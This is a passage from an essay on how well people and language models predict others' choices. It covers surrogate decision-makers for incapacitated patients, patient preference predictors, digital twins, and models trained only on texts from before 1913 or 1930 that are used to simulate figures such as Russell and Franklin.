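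The designers can get a rough idea of $g$ by holding back a whole kind of event. They could train a version of the system without the diesel spill and see whether it predicts what Mara did about the spill, then do the same for burst mains and the faulty probe. This is a harder test than holding back a random tenth of the logs, where nearly every test case resembles something in the training data. If the system can't predict her response to diesel, they have little reason to trust it about poison. Correct predictions would be encouraging, but they wouldn't establish much about an attack, because there are only a handful of emergencies to test on and an attack differs from them more than they differ from each other.

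Even a perfect score would leave open whether Mara would have approved Tuesday's request if the contractor had written instead of phoning.

### Relatives predicting patients' choices

When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) say in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that the best test would compare the relative's decision with what the patient wants at the time. Nobody can find that out, so researchers describe imaginary illnesses to competent people and ask which treatments they would want. Separately, they ask each person's relative or another surrogate to predict the answers.

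A 2006 review by the same team covered 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. A later review of studies on planning for dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, lists results from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

In a typical scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake. What would you have said if the doctor had asked whether to revive you should your heart stop? The answer is a competent person's opinion about an imaginary coma. Broström's distinction implies that a relative could predict every such answer correctly and still be wrong about the patient in the hospital bed. Shalowitz and colleagues think surrogates may do worse in real cases, because they are under stress and may find the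 medical facts hard to follow.

The raw percentages can also hide how little surrogates know about an individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of 200 patients and their surrogates, described several strokes and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, the choice was between no treatment and a drug that dissolves blood clots, and 96% of the surrogates predicted correctly. But nearly everyone wanted the drug. Since 97.5% of patients chose it and 97.5% of surrogates predicted it, we would expect them to agree by luck with probability

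$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 0.951.$$

A statistic called kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the surrogates achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only five patients refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted the refusal. With so few refusals, a low kappa is not conclusive. But in another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, the surrogates split evenly between yes and no, and kappa was −0.02.

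The evidence is mixed on whether discussing a patient's wishes beforehand helps surrogates predict them. In the 2006 review, neither discussion nor letting patients choose their own surrogate improved accuracy. The dementia review includes a 1994 study in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, on older couples' knowledge of each other's wishes, notes that discussion seems mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, discussion may increase surrogates' confidence more than their knowledge.

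### Predicting patients with a computer

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were easier than the scenarios in the full review, so both figures are well above 68%. As with the digital twins, knowing the person added surprisingly little accuracy beyond knowing what people generally want.

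That is a reason to doubt surrogates, but it doesn't make the rule a good guide to unusual patients. The rule relies partly on a survey in which 75% of American adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. It gives the wrong answer for anyone who would want to be kept alive. Shalowitz and colleagues propose adding characteristics such as age, religion and education, which would help only if people's choices vary with those characteristics.

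Some critics object to this kind of evidence even when it is accurate. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that it resembles the "naked statistical evidence" that worries lawyers. We would hesitate to fine someone in a crowd for not buying a ticket just because most of the crowd hadn't. Similarly, a patient's family might reasonably want evidence about the patient herself before accepting a prediction based on women like her.

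In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor. This would be a language model adapted to a patient's own writing and past decisions, using sources such as emails, social media posts and medical records, to predict which treatment the patient would choose. The proposal partly answers Sharadin, since the patient's own words are evidence about the patient. But the prediction would only look personal if the model made little use of them and mostly gave the typical answer for someone of that age and background.

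Tests on related tasks suggest this risk is real. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4 and three other older models, then had the models answer a 60-question personality test as those people. The models didn't consistently predict better with the posts than with no personal text. Their predictions were often worse for people with very high or low scores, yet a patient with unusual wishes would benefit most from a personal predictor. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reaches the conclusion in its title, which is discouraging for any predictor that relies on what people say about their lives.

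Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews were more useful than the Facebook posts, at least for predicting survey answers, and newer models may make better use of a person's writing. A direct test would follow the design of the surrogate studies, though it would still rely on imagined illnesses. Researchers would build the predictor from a person's past writing, then compare it with a relative and the simple 1% rule on the same scenarios to see which best predicts the answers of the patients who disagree with the majority.

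Families may want other things more than accuracy. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Using a predictor appealed to 21 of them. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on a prediction of the patient's choice. A surrogate who decides this way may still make the right decision after predicting the patient's choice wrongly. Many interviewees thought that the surrogate, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

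### Models trained only on old texts

One obstacle with historical figures is that modern models know too much. When people in the Twin-2K-500 survey estimated how many African countries are in the United Nations, an arbitrary number shown beforehand influenced their guesses. The number didn't influence their digital twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54. A model playing Franklin would have to ignore far more of what it knows.

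Telling the model the date may not be enough to improve its predictions. Zhang and Ma tested twins against surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, and gave the models the date, the state of the pandemic or recent news. The models usually recognised this information, but it made little difference to how well they predicted people's answers. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy, for example, stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whichever information it had.

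Another approach is to train a model only on texts written before a certain date. Talkie, a language model released in April 2026, has a cutoff of 1930, and researchers in Zurich have trained models with a cutoff of 1913. These models should be less likely to interpret the past through later events, because those events are not in their training data.

But these models learn from a body of writing, and no one person ever held all the opinions in it. Books and newspapers overrepresent people who could write and get published, and the training data contains only what survived and was later scanned. When asked what a particular author would say, such a model draws on that author's books and a vast amount of text by other people. The digital-twin studies give us reason to expect an answer like that of a typical educated writer of the period, with a few of the author's best-known opinions added.

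Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. A library may have the wrong date for a book, or a scan of an old novel may include an introduction from the 1960s. If developers use a modern model to teach the old one how to hold a conversation, that can introduce modern assumptions. Developers can check for leaks by asking about later events that nobody could have predicted in detail. If a 1930 model gives the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor, its training included later material. But a model that can't answer these questions may still have absorbed general attitudes from later texts, which are harder to detect.

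The best way to check such a model's answers about later technology is to compare them with the views of people who lived past the cutoff. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had published a great deal by 1913, and he lived until 1970. Researchers could describe nuclear weapons to a model with a 1913 cutoff, ask what Russell would think of them, and compare the answer with what he wrote. His views changed, so they would have to choose which period to use. In the late 1940s he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. By 1955 he and Albert Einstein were warning that a war with such weapons might end the human race. If the model's answer matched neither position, it might have represented Russell poorly, or it might only have lacked information about the two world wars he had lived through.

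Testing one author would prove little, so the test should use hundreds of authors who wrote both before and after the cutoff, and many later inventions. It should also include the comparison that was revealing for digital twins. If the model predicts Russell's views no better when given his name than when given only the description "a philosopher of 1913", it hasn't captured anything particular to him.

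A prediction of Franklin's reaction to an invention can be checked only if he lived to see it. In 1783 he watched some of the first balloon flights in Paris, and a few months later he wrote that an invasion force of five thousand balloons, carrying two men each, would cost no more than five warships. A model with a cutoff of 1780 could be tested on whether it predicts that he would think of invasions, if enough text from before then survives to train one. Success would be some evidence that the model can predict his reaction to a machine he could watch, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what he would think of a language model.
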